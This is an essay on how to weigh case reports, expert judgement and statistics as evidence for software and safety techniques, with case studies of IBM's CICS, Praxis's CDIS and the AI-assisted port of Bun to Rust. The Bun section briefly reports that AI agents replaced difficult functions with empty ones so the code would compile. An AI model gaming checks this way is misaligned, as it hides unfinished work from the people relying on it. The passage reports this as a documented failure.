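# Evidence that software and safety techniques work: case reports, expert judgement and statistics

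## What does it take to show that one technique beats another?

Software engineers choose among many techniques for specifying, writing, checking and maintaining programs. A technique here means any method, tool, notation, process or safeguard meant to improve software or make it safer. Adopting a new one takes money and retraining, and in aircraft or medical devices a bad choice can kill people. People who promote a technique usually claim that it produces cheaper, more reliable or safer software than a team would otherwise write. Whether they are right is an empirical question, and software engineers have argued for decades about what evidence would settle it.

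Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass (1994), in *Science and Substance*, complained that much of what software engineers believed about the best approaches rested on anecdotes, gut feelings, expert opinion and flawed research. Standards bodies had by then issued more than 250 software-engineering standards, and often wrote methods into them without any published quantitative evidence of benefit. Vendors advertised productivity gains of 250 per cent. The three traced part of the trouble to a habit they called "analytical advocacy research". A researcher describes a new concept in detail, derives its benefits by reasoning and recommends it to practitioners; other researchers repeat the reasoning, and after a while their agreement passes for evidence. Against this they proposed five questions for any research claim:

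1. Does the claim rest on empirical evaluation and data?
2. Did the researchers design the experiment correctly?
3. Did they study a toy situation or a real one?
4. Did their measurements suit the goals of the experiment?
5. Did the experiment run for long enough?

Poor design had, by their account, already misled the field about flowcharts and structured programming. Duration can matter just as much. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory compared projects written in the language Ada with equivalent ones in Fortran, and the first Ada projects came out worse in both productivity and quality. The laboratory kept going until each team had at least three major Ada projects behind it, and by then Ada showed significant benefits: the programmers had begun by writing Fortran-like programs in Ada and only later used what the new language offered. Had the study stopped early, it would have given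 the opposite answer. (Teams with three more projects behind them may also have improved for reasons unrelated to Ada, which is a problem of design and not of duration.)

### From a slogan to a testable claim

The claim that formal methods improve quality is too vague for any study to confirm or refute, because nearly every word in it is open to interpretation. Formal methods are techniques that specify or verify software with mathematical logic. They had many adherents in 1994, and a British interim defence standard made them mandatory for safety-critical systems.

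"Formal methods" covers many notations and degrees of use, from writing a specification in a precise notation to proving correctness at each stage of development, so a claim that they work better has to specify the technique. It also needs a technique to compare against. Fenton and colleagues suggested a demanding comparison, traditional structured methods with enhanced testing, because a team that spends more effort on its software will probably improve it with almost any technique. They also doubted that enough developers could learn to use formal methods properly, and a result from gifted mathematicians would not answer that doubt. The claim therefore has to specify the users and the kind of system, since a result from one group or system may not apply to another.

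A claim about "quality" must name an outcome that somebody can observe, and the choice of outcome can affect which technique appears better. In an experiment by Weinberg and Schulman, six programming teams each received a different goal. Each team did well on its own goal and poorly on the other five, so any of the six could have claimed success. Finally, the claim should state the size of the effect, because a 2 per cent drop in failures would hardly justify retraining a department.

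A testable version of the claim might compare two similar groups of engineers with the same budget. One group, with three months' training, specifies railway signalling software in a given formal notation and proves the design against that specification. The other uses structured methods with enhanced testing. The claim would be that the first group's software will have at least 30 per cent fewer operational failures a year after release. A study could show this to be wrong.

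Not all software research claims that one technique beats another. Shaw (2002), in *What makes good research in software engineering?*, objected that critics of the field took the classical experiment as their model, when good software research is much broader. She classified the abstracts of forty papers accepted for a leading conference that year. By a count of her table, fifteen relied on a worked example and fourteen on experience in use. A working system can be persuasive evidence that something is possible at all, and informal early reports may justify further exploratory work. This defence seems right, but it does not extend to claims that a technique beats a rival, since a worked example usually doesn't include a comparison.

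### Claims about techniques and claims about systems

Thirteen years after the 1994 complaint, *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report by an expert committee, still described a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often and how badly software fails, how dependable existing systems are, how well existing and proposed development methods work, and what benefits certification brings. One reason was that failed software leaves no physical traces, such as fractured spars or metal fatigue, for investigators to examine. They need design documents, code and event logs, and often only the manufacturer, who may have a conflict of interest, has the expertise to read them. Another reason was that nobody systematically collected reports of significant failures.

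Anecdotes, however, were plentiful. The committee thought they often helped identify areas of concern and promising research, but did little to establish a sound basis for policy on dependability. It therefore mostly refrained from endorsing particular techniques. It did see "some evidence" that formal methods become the cheaper option as the demand for dependability rises, and cited an article by Peter Amey about savings on projects that had used them.

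A National Research Council committee concluded from this shortage of data that nobody should declare a system dependable because of the method used to build it. The developer has to present evidence about the system itself, in an explicit argument that others can assess independently. The committee called this argument a dependability case. Its counterpart in safety engineering is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

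Showing that one technique beats another means showing that it tends to give better results across many projects. This does not establish that a particular system is safe, because that system has to meet an absolute standard. If a technique halves dangerous failures, a system that would have had ten a year will still have five, and no hospital would call it safe. Evidence for the technique is relevant to the safety case, but it cannot replace evidence about the system.

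The National Research Council argued that the excellent record of software in civil aircraft does not show that any of the processes in DO-178B, the standard certifiers use to judge that software, are necessary or cost-effective. Many in the field credit the standard, but safety culture might explain much of the record, because developers who know that lives depend on their code tend to pay meticulous attention to detail and welcome criticism.

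### Four kinds of evidence

In *Experimental Models for Software Diagnosis*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Zelkowitz and Wallace (1996) pointed out that researchers can study the same new testing tool in a dozen ways. Most of the evidence engineers cite falls into four broad kinds.

A team could use the tool on its next project and write a case report, which is an account of one project, system or incident without a comparison group. A well-known example is IBM and Oxford University's account of respecifying part of a commercial product in a formal notation. Readers of a case report have to judge for themselves what would have happened on the same project without the tool.

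Or the team could ask people who have used the tool whether they think it helped. Their answers would be expert judgement, which is a specialist's opinion used as evidence, whether volunteered or collected by a set procedure. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) summarises a survey of 564 Microsoft developers, which found that beliefs varied from project to project and did not necessarily match the evidence from the developers' own projects. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020) adds, from the same research, that programmers formed their strong beliefs mainly from personal experience and not from published findings. Published findings do not always help, though. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites a literature survey that found only ten papers testing the widespread belief that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix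 the longer it stays in a system. Five of the papers supported the belief and five did not.

An observational comparison looks at projects or teams that chose their own techniques, such as groups that adopted the testing tool and groups that did not. Microsoft's experience with two versions of Windows is an example. Windows 2000 went through an expensive security evaluation under an international scheme, the Common Criteria. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added steps such as threat modelling and automated code analysis during development. Before it had been evaluated under the scheme, this version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in the field that Windows 2000 had. The National Research Council concluded that the added steps had worked. They may well have, but Windows Server 2003 also came later, when Microsoft had more experience of attacks, and the company introduced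 several steps together, so the comparison cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

Experience may be a confounder in this example, meaning a factor that is linked to both the choice of technique and the outcome, and whose effect can be mistaken for the technique's. Zelkowitz and Wallace give the simplest case, in which students use one method and professionals another. A difference in results could then come from the method or from the people, and collecting more data under the same arrangement would not help us tell which.

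They recommend mixing students and professionals at random across both methods. Such random assignment leads to the fourth kind of evidence, the controlled experiment, in which the investigator decides who uses the technique, ideally at random. If twenty programmers take part in a two-hour session and half of them, chosen at random, get the testing tool, experience will be spread across both groups, apart from chance differences. So will confounders that nobody has thought of, which an observational comparison cannot adjust for.

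Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used the design on real work. They worked at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they already knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the programmer could use AI tools. Because each programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers could not account for the result. The outcome was the relative change in working time,

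$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time with AI disallowed}} - 1 .$$

The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took an estimated 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

### Chance

The trial's estimate of a 19 per cent slowdown had a confidence interval of +2 to +39 per cent, which is consistent with both a trivial slowdown and a severe one. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 per cent. METR (2025) noted that one end of the interval is close to zero, while the whole interval is far from the programmers' forecasts. The trial is therefore better evidence that the programmers overestimated the benefit of AI than that AI slowed them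 down.

The figure is also out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from −38 to +9), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less (from −15 to +9). Both intervals include zero. METR considered these results unreliable because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Random assignment cannot correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that programmers submit. METR thought the true gain was probably larger.

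Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Zelkowitz and Wallace estimated that an experiment with realistic projects needs about 20 to 40 replications for good statistical validity. Cost usually limited the number to between two and four, since even a small industrial experiment might take six months to a year of staff time. If an experiment gives a testing tool to two of four teams, chosen at random, and records the order in which all four finish, there are six ways to choose the pair. Even if the tool were useless, the teams using it would finish first and second one time in six. The usual convention allows a false alarm at most one time in twenty, so no order of finish could count as a detection, and the experiment has no power however good the tool is.

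### Measurement and setting

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property it is said to measure. Fenton and colleagues mention a study that measured product quality by lines of code, a measure few programmers would accept. Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose a team changes its programming language and then finds more errors in testing. Zelkowitz and Wallace observe that the new language may help the team catch errors, or it may lead them to make more, in which case many others probably remain.

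A surrogate measure is a quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters, as when researchers count defects because accidents are too rare or too slow to count. A surrogate can mislead even when measured accurately, if it does not change with the real outcome. At IBM, Ed Adams examined nine large software products, each with many thousands of years of logged use worldwide. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use, on average. Only about 2 per cent caused failures more often than once in 50 years. A testing technique could therefore find far more faults than its rival and leave the software hardly more reliable, if most of the faults it found were ones that rarely cause failures.

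A result has external validity if it holds outside the people, tasks and systems in the study. Becker and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment, by Peng and colleagues, in which AI assistance sped programmers up by 56 per cent. The task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work and probably resembles much of the AI system's training data. This speedup does not contradict the slowdown in mature projects, because the two results come from different tasks, people and tools. Neither supports a claim about programmers in general.

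### How much an observation should change a belief

The likelihood ratio says how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})} .$$

Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

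Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of a trouble-free release if the testing tool works, and a 40 per cent chance if it does not. An engineer picks one project before anyone knows how it will turn out, and it goes well. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so even odds that the tool works become three to two. Now suppose a vendor with twenty customers publishes one success story. The vendor would almost certainly have had a success to publish whether or not the tool works, so the ratio is barely above 1. The two accounts might be word-for-word the same, but the engineer's is stronger evidence because the project was chosen before its outcome was known.

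The same calculation shows how low power weakens a study's evidence. With a false-alarm rate of one in twenty and a power of 80 per cent, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. At a power of 20 per cent, the ratio is only 4. A negative result from the stronger study has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, about 0.2, and counts heavily against the technique. A negative result from the weaker study has a ratio of 0.80/0.95, about 0.84, so a small experiment that "found no effect" should barely change an engineer's opinion of the technique.

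## What can a case report establish?

A single project can show that something is possible and can refute a claim that something always or never happens. In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, Hall (1990) used a case study and other real examples to argue against the belief that formal methods are difficult, expensive and not widely useful. Such examples can refute only the strongest form of that belief. One inexpensive project shows that formal methods are not always expensive, but they might still be expensive nine times out of ten.

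A case can also show how a technique has its effect. Engineers at Praxis, the British company where Hall worked, tried to prove part of an air traffic system correct and found a fault in how its processes ran side by side. According to Finney (1998), in *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, testing would not have exposed it. This case doesn't show how often proof finds such faults, but it suggests the hypothesis that proof may be worth the effort mainly in code where many processes run at once.

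A case report cannot establish a technique's average effect. Effects differ from project to project, so estimating an average requires many projects with and without the technique. Researchers have attempted this for formal methods, using teams of students. Even for the one project in a case report, nobody observed what would have happened without the technique.

A case report also cannot separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the team. People who volunteer to try a new notation may be more able than their colleagues, and their managers may watch them more closely. Susan Gerhart, Dan Craigen and Ted Ralston surveyed twelve industrial projects that had used formal methods. Fenton and colleagues quote them as finding so many interwoven factors in every case that they could not tell how much credit belonged to formal methods and how much to other factors, such as the quality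 of the people.

### IBM's CICS and the Z notation

The most famous of the twelve projects was CICS, an IBM system that banks, insurers and airlines use daily. IBM worked with Oxford University to rewrite the specifications for parts of it in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. The version released in June 1990 had 268,000 lines of new or modified code, of which 37,000 came from Z specifications and designs. Another 500,000 lines were unchanged.

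IBM estimated that Z had cut the development cost of the release by 9 per cent, or almost $5.5 million. In the first eight months after release, customers reported about 60 per cent fewer problems in the code specified in Z than in the rest. IBM and Oxford shared a Queen's Award for the work in 1992. But Fenton and colleagues objected that the published results did not include the data behind these claims.

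Finney, whose doctoral thesis Fenton supervised, went through the published accounts claim by claim. The only graph of problems per thousand lines had no scale on its vertical axis. The accounts also left unclear whether IBM had compared the Z code with the other new code or with the whole product, most of which was old. IBM had not chosen the Z modules at random. If some were rewrites of existing modules, they should have improved in any notation, because IBM already knew where the weak points were. The programmers using Z may also have had closer supervision, and specialists from Oxford helped them. Even the IBM and Oxford participants who published the 2.5 figure advised caution, since many customers do not move to a new release straight away.

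The cost saving is harder still to check. IBM based it on the fall in programmer days spent fixing problems, and Finney could only guess at the calculation. Her reconstruction was

$$\text{saving} = c \times 37 \times (y - x),$$

where $c$ is a standard cost of fixing one problem, and $x$ and $y$ are the problems per thousand lines with and without Z. The formula leaves out the time spent on writing the specifications and learning the notation. The size of the saving is also surprising. The Z code made up about 14 per cent of the new and modified lines. If those lines would otherwise have cost the average amount, a saving of 9 per cent on the whole release means that Z removed about two-thirds of their cost, purely through less fixing. That could be true if IBM had picked unusually troublesome modules, but then the saving would not carry over to ordinary ones.

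Finney notes that two advocates of formal methods, Bowen and Hinchey, used the 9 per cent figure as their main counterexample to the "myth" that formal methods delay development. A single true counterexample refutes a universal claim, but nobody outside IBM could check whether this one was true.

The case shows that commercial programmers could use Z on a large product and ship it. In the graph, the Z code had more problems than the rest in the early design stages and fewer later, which hints at a mechanism. Finney's explanation was that a rigorous notation forces people to face a problem's complications early, so they make more of their mistakes while mistakes are still easy to fix.

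### The CDIS air traffic system

Praxis, by contrast, gave outside researchers its development records and fault reports for CDIS, an information display for London's air traffic controllers. It had delivered the system, which had nearly 200,000 lines of code, to the Civil Aviation Authority in 1992. Anthony Hall, who led the project, had already claimed that formal methods helped Praxis build the right system at no extra cost. *Investigating the influence of formal methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) presents the analysis of the company's data.

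They sorted the modules by the way Praxis had designed them, which was formally for some and informally for others, and traced about 3,000 fault reports from before delivery to the code that had changed as a result. They then looked at unit testing, in which programmers test each module separately, and at changes made between delivery and June 1994. Finney gives the figures:

| Measure | Formal design | Informal design |
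|---|---|---|
| Code changes per 1,000 lines before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module in unit testing | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Code changes per 1,000 lines after delivery | 0.58 | 1.61 |

The formally and informally designed code looked almost the same before delivery. After delivery, the informally designed code needed nearly three times as many changes per line, which appears to clearly favour formal design.

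Comparing the formally and informally designed modules doesn't show whether formal design improved the code, because Praxis had not assigned the designs at random. It had concentrated formal design in the critical modules and given those to its best developers, who might have produced better code with any technique. It had used informal design for the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. Both choices would make the formally designed modules look better even if formal design had no effect. But Praxis had also written a formal specification of the system's core functions before design began. The informally designed modules may have benefited from that specification, which would make the measured difference understate the effect of formal methods. An audit found unusually simple, loosely connected modules throughout the system, whichever way Praxis had designed them. The researchers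 thought this was probably a result of the formal specification, but they could not rule out other causes.

They did not have enough background data on developers and teams to correct for any of this, and they concluded that they had no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code than informal design. In his lecture notes, *Empirical Software Engineering*, Tian (2014) sums up the study as "inconclusive, but some indications", which seems fair. The difference after delivery is weak evidence for formal design, much weaker than a ratio of nearly three would suggest.

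### Bun's port to Rust

A case report can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, as a recent example shows. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it in 11 days from Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked in parallel. One instance wrote each piece of code and two others looked for faults in it. Sumner merged the result once Bun's existing test suite, about 60,000 tests on Linux, passed on every platform. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in the outcome.

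Even so, the port proves that AI agents supervised by an expert can translate a program of this size until it passes its tests. Outsiders confirmed parts of the story. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, a widely used programming tool that runs on Bun. Kelley, who created Zig, is probably the least sympathetic source available. His *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) is scathing about Bun's code, but it also admits that he had not thought the technology was ready and that Sumner had done it.

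Nobody ran a comparison to test whether the agents were faster than people. Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. People can misjudge such things badly, as the programmers in METR's trial did, but this gap is very wide. Even if he overestimated the time by a factor of five, the engineers would have needed more than ten weeks. How long the port took also depends on when it counts as finished. Sumner merged it on 14 May, when by his own account he was not yet confident enough to release it. The stable version came out on 20 August, after several promised dates had passed. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced many new features and about 2,900 fixes in the same release, so it would be wrong to count all fourteen weeks between the merge and the release as part of the port.

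The claim that Bun is better in Rust lacks a fair comparison. Sumner reported that the new version was 2 to 5 per cent faster and about 20 per cent smaller on Linux and Windows. Both figures compare it with the last Zig version, which had not received the same months of attention. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, suggested the missing alternative of putting the same AI-assisted effort into disciplined Zig code.

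Kelley gave reasons to expect that much of the gain would have appeared in Zig as well. Sumner credited the extra speed to an optimisation that works across the whole program when its parts are joined, and Kelley replied that Zig had supported this for as long as Bun had existed. He also argued that the work on size was unrelated to the change of language. Sumner's figures partly support this. The initial port accounted for only 6.8 of the 18 megabytes by which the Linux version shrank, and Sumner attributed even that largely to overuse of one feature of Zig. A rival version called Cruller, still written in Zig, shrank from 88 to 73 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig*. But Cruller leaves out the package manager and other parts of Bun, so this is not a fair comparison either.

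The evidence on memory is better because the report gives a mechanism and describes an earlier attempt to fix the problem in Zig, though it does not measure what a determined effort in Zig would have achieved. After 2,000 repeated builds, the Zig version used 6,745 megabytes and the Rust version used 609. Rust runs clean-up code automatically when a value goes out of use, while in Zig the programmer has to request it everywhere it is needed. Sumner's team had already tried a similar repair in Zig but had not merged it, partly because they could not be confident in it without automatic clean-up.

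The result may not apply to many other teams, because few projects have everything the port needed. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing whether the port would work.

### When only successes reach print

A vendor with twenty customers can almost always find one success to publish, so such a story is weak evidence that the vendor's technique works. Suppose that projects using a technique succeed 30 per cent of the time if it works and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. Even if a team announces beforehand that it will try the technique and report the result, and then succeeds, the likelihood ratio is only 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, which raises an even chance that the technique works to 60 per cent.

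Now suppose that twenty teams try it independently and that the public hears only of a success. The observation is then that at least one of the twenty succeeded, and its likelihood ratio is

$$LR = \frac{1 - 0.7^{20}}{1 - 0.8^{20}} = \frac{0.9992}{0.9885} \approx 1.01 .$$

A ratio so close to 1 raises a probability of 50 per cent only to 50.3 per cent. If none of the twenty had a success to publish, the ratio would be $0.7^{20}/0.8^{20}$, or about 0.07, which is far stronger evidence, but against the technique.

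Readers seldom know how many teams tried a technique, so they can't tell how much weight a published success deserves. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 if one team tried and 1.24 if five did. Complete reporting helps, but even with twenty honest reports it is hard to tell a success rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent. If all twenty teams published, the ratio would be about 1.8 with six successes and about 0.6 with four.

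If the Bun port had failed, people would probably have found out, which makes it better evidence in this respect than most success stories. Sumner's working copy was public before anyone knew how the port would end, and people were already arguing about it. He wrote at the time that there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that legerdemain, a user of the forum Hacker News, later quoted. We still don't know how many attempts elsewhere failed in private.

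### What makes a case report strong

A strong report has a baseline of earlier results from comparable work, measured in the same way. IBM's participants wrote that customers had reported far fewer problems with the new CICS release than with previous ones. But Finney pointed out that they did not say whether they had counted problems from only the first eight months of each older release or from its whole life. If they counted the whole life, the new release was bound to look better.

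The team should also choose its measures before it starts. Pfleeger and Hatton complained that people tend to think of evaluation only after they have used a technology. They can then choose whichever measure came out well, which is selective reporting within a single project. Tian cites guidelines for empirical studies that warn against repeatedly searching the same data for a result. Sumner's main measure avoided this problem because the test suite existed before the port and did not depend on the language. But it was still a surrogate for working software. The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. One involved a check in the Zig code that also did some necessary work. The Rust version dropped the whole line from release builds, so users got the fault even though the test builds behaved correctly.

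Sumner did list those regressions, along with false starts such as agents overwriting each other's work and replacing difficult functions with empty ones so that the code would compile. Reporting such failures makes a case more credible and helps anyone who wants to repeat the work.

Finally, a strong report tests rival explanations, and the best defence of the case study as a research method begins with its ability to do this. A single project has one outcome but yields many observations along the way, and a rival explanation that fits the outcome may not fit those observations. Case studies also take place under real working conditions, which experimenters can rarely afford to reproduce twenty or more times.

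British Aerospace's trusted gateway, a small device that stops classified messages from leaking between two computer systems, is an example of this. The company had two separate teams build it, one with its usual methods and one that added formal specification. This comparison goes beyond an ordinary case report, but one team on each side is too few to estimate an average effect. A log of the questions that each team's analyst asked about the requirements is more informative. Finney converted it into approximate counts, which show that the analyst using the formal notation asked about 60 questions and the other about 40. The difference lay in questions about data (19 against 4) and exceptional conditions (8 against 3), both of which a formal specification requires its writer to define. Each analyst asked about 24 questions on what the device should do and eight or nine on design constraints,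 whereas one would expect a merely more diligent analyst to ask more questions of every kind.

Those questions uncovered an exceptional condition that the customer's requirements had left out. The conventional team missed it, and its finished code failed the other team's tests. Repairing the code raised its score on a standard measure of complexity from 10 to 74. This is good evidence that formal specification prevented a fault in at least one case, by a known mechanism. The evidence about cost is much weaker. The formal team spent 81 per cent of its budget and the conventional team 87 per cent, but the two engineers who designed the systems differed in experience, which could easily explain the gap.

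## When does expert judgement deserve weight?

Johann Schumann researches software verification at NASA's Ames centre and has worked since his 1991 doctorate on automated theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser asked him how much safer formal methods make a system than normal engineering with extensive testing, and whether anyone had tested this. Schumann intuitively thought they could substantially increase safety, but he knew of no empirical test and thought one would be very hard to carry out without bias.

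Specialists' general endorsement of formal methods is weak evidence on its own, much like a vendor's success story. Specialists who decide that formal methods are useless probably move to another field, so interviews with people working on formal verification will produce mostly favourable opinions, whether or not the methods make systems safer.

Other parts of his answer deserve more weight. He thought formal methods were extremely beneficial for showing that a program never does certain well-understood things, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of its allotted memory. He also said that, in his experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and that he expected at least as many bugs in the specification of a reasonably complex program as in its code. A specialist has little reason to say such things about his own field unless he believes them.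 To judge whether he is right, we also need to know how he could have learned them.

### How people become reliable judges

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgements were commonly flawed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only where the environment offers reliable cues to what will happen and they can practise for a long time with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular incidents found cues that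 had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Much of a programmer's work meets these conditions. Someone who misuses a library function often learns of it within seconds from the compiler or a failing test, and programmers get this kind of feedback many times a week. An experienced programmer's hunch about the cause of a crash is therefore worth following up.

Judging whether one technique works better than another is much harder to learn. A project can take a year or more, so an engineer may see only a few dozen in a career. Like the reader of a case report, the engineer never sees the same project done another way. Feedback about safety is even scarcer, because an engineer can work on dangerous systems for decades without seeing a serious accident.

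Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings that teach people the wrong lessons. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A manager who always gives a favourite technique to the best developers, as Praxis did with formal design on CDIS, is in a similar position. The technique will keep succeeding, and the manager will grow more certain of it, even if it contributes nothing.

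Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is of low quality. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could predict how each would do. He still felt this after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. The programmers in METR's trial were similarly wrong about their own speed with AI tools, even after they had finished the work.

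Expertise in one task also doesn't carry over to the next. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Schumann's expertise is probably fractionated too. When a proof fails because a formula is wrong, he finds out soon, so his remark about long formulas rests on good feedback. (If anything, he may be too optimistic, since a formula that wrongly permits something dangerous may not make any proof fail.) But he doesn't get accident rates for otherwise similar systems built with and without formal methods, so he lacks such feedback on whether the methods prevent accidents.

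### Which safety judgements can be valid?

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, asked whether experts have any advantage in estimating the risk of major accidents. An expert might have information that others lack, understand the causes better, or be good at forecasting.

Extra information does not seem to improve estimates much. In one experiment, insurance underwriters estimated death rates, a subject they dealt with at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. There have been too few major accidents to learn from. Standards also demand such low failure rates of safety-critical systems that nobody will ever find out whether an estimate was right. General forecasting skill is more promising, because a large competition identified "superforecasters", people who predicted world events unusually accurately. But most of the questions concerned politics and other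 news, so the winners may simply have known more about current affairs.

The best argument for trusting experts is that they understand causes. Engineers can calculate how a loaded structure will behave or how a fire will develop because a few well-known physical laws govern the outcome. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only about well-understood, local causal mechanisms. If an expert says that a control system will have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, Rae and Alexander would treat the number as an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, because the expert cannot estimate the rate itself.

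By this criterion, Schumann is credible when he says that a proof can rule out writing past the end of memory. To be as credible in saying that the proof makes a system substantially safer, he would also have to know what share of accidents such errors cause, how often the specification is wrong, and whether teams that have a proof become less careful about testing.

Rae and Alexander's evidence that experts have no general advantage is thin. They cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' and lay people's judgements of risk, but none of the eight measured whose estimates were more accurate, so they cannot show that experts do no better. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* is less critical, arguing that experts are probably not as uniformly bad at prediction as early critics suggested and can improve greatly with better methods. It adds that an expert's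 explanation can be useful even when the forecast is not, and that engineers designing an earthquake-resistant building, for example, will always need a geologist.

Experts can also suggest what might go wrong, and others can then check their suggestions. In Klein's "premortem", a team describes its plan and then imagines that the project has been a disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the team collects them, starting with the leader's. People can investigate a hazard without trusting the estimates of the person who thought of it.

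### What engineers believe, and why

Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, describe the survey of 564 Microsoft developers. They invited about 2,500 people to rate their agreement with sixteen claims, mostly from published research, on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents then ranked the sources of their most strongly held opinions. They included personal experience 1,033 times, nearly always at the top. They included research papers only 257 times and tended to place them below colleagues, managers and trade magazines.

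Developers' agreement with a claim is a poor guide to the evidence for it. The developers agreed most strongly that code review improves quality (4.48 on average), and research has backed this since the 1970s. They agreed almost as strongly about coding standards (4.18), but the researchers could find only one published study, which showed scant evidence of a benefit. They agreed least that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature (2.63), although the researchers considered the evidence for that claim pretty strong.

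Devanbu and colleagues then examined in detail the disputed claim that teams spread over several places write code as good as teams in one place do. Developers on an operating system tended to disagree, while those on a web service tended to agree. Each project had around 8,000 developers in more than 100 buildings, so both groups had seen plenty of distributed work.

For each of roughly 400,000 files per project, the researchers counted bug fixes. They adjusted for the file's size, how often it had changed, how many people had worked on it and how much of the work the main contributor had done. Then they added whether at least three-quarters of the changes had come from a single building, city, region or country. They measured what location added with

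$$f^2 = \frac{R^2_{AB} - R^2_A}{1 - R^2_{AB}},$$

where $R^2_A$ is the share of the variation in bug fixes that the other factors explain and $R^2_{AB}$ is the share explained once location joins them. By convention, an effect counts as small from about 0.02. The largest value in either project was 0.0035. Files written mostly in one building had slightly fewer fixes than expected, while files written mostly in one region or country had slightly more.

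Only the web developers' opinion fitted their data, but the operating-system developers may have noticed a real pattern and mistaken its cause. In an earlier study of Windows Vista, components written in several buildings had 15 per cent more defects than others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of developers. That adjustment is debatable, because if spreading work across sites brings more people into each file, adjusting for the number of people removes part of the effect. Defect counts also exclude delay and frustration, which the developers may have had in mind.

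Safety engineers rely on similar sources. Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 safety practitioners for *System Safety Practice* (2018), recruiting them mainly through online groups, mailing lists and personal contacts. The 97 who rated seven sources of knowledge for safety decisions gave the highest ratings to expert opinion, experience from earlier safety projects and case reports. Of the 58 who gave an opinion on formal methods, 69 per cent expected a medium or high positive impact on safety. The scale ran from no impact to high impact, so respondents could not say that formal methods do harm.

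These opinions had little research behind them, as Gleirscher and Nyokabi searched for published empirical studies of how well practitioners' methods prevent software from contributing to hazards and found none. They also warn that what their respondents think of formal methods is separate from whether the methods work. In *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021) consulted 29 safety experts about how they analyse accidents and errors. Practitioners favoured methods that were easy to use and came with guidance, while researchers favoured comprehensive ones. A method may therefore be popular only because it is convenient.

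The 58 opinions are also not 58 independent observations, because safety engineers read many of the same accident reports and follow many of the same standards, which are often written expert opinion themselves. If those reports and standards are wrong, many of the engineers will be wrong in the same direction.

### Structured elicitation

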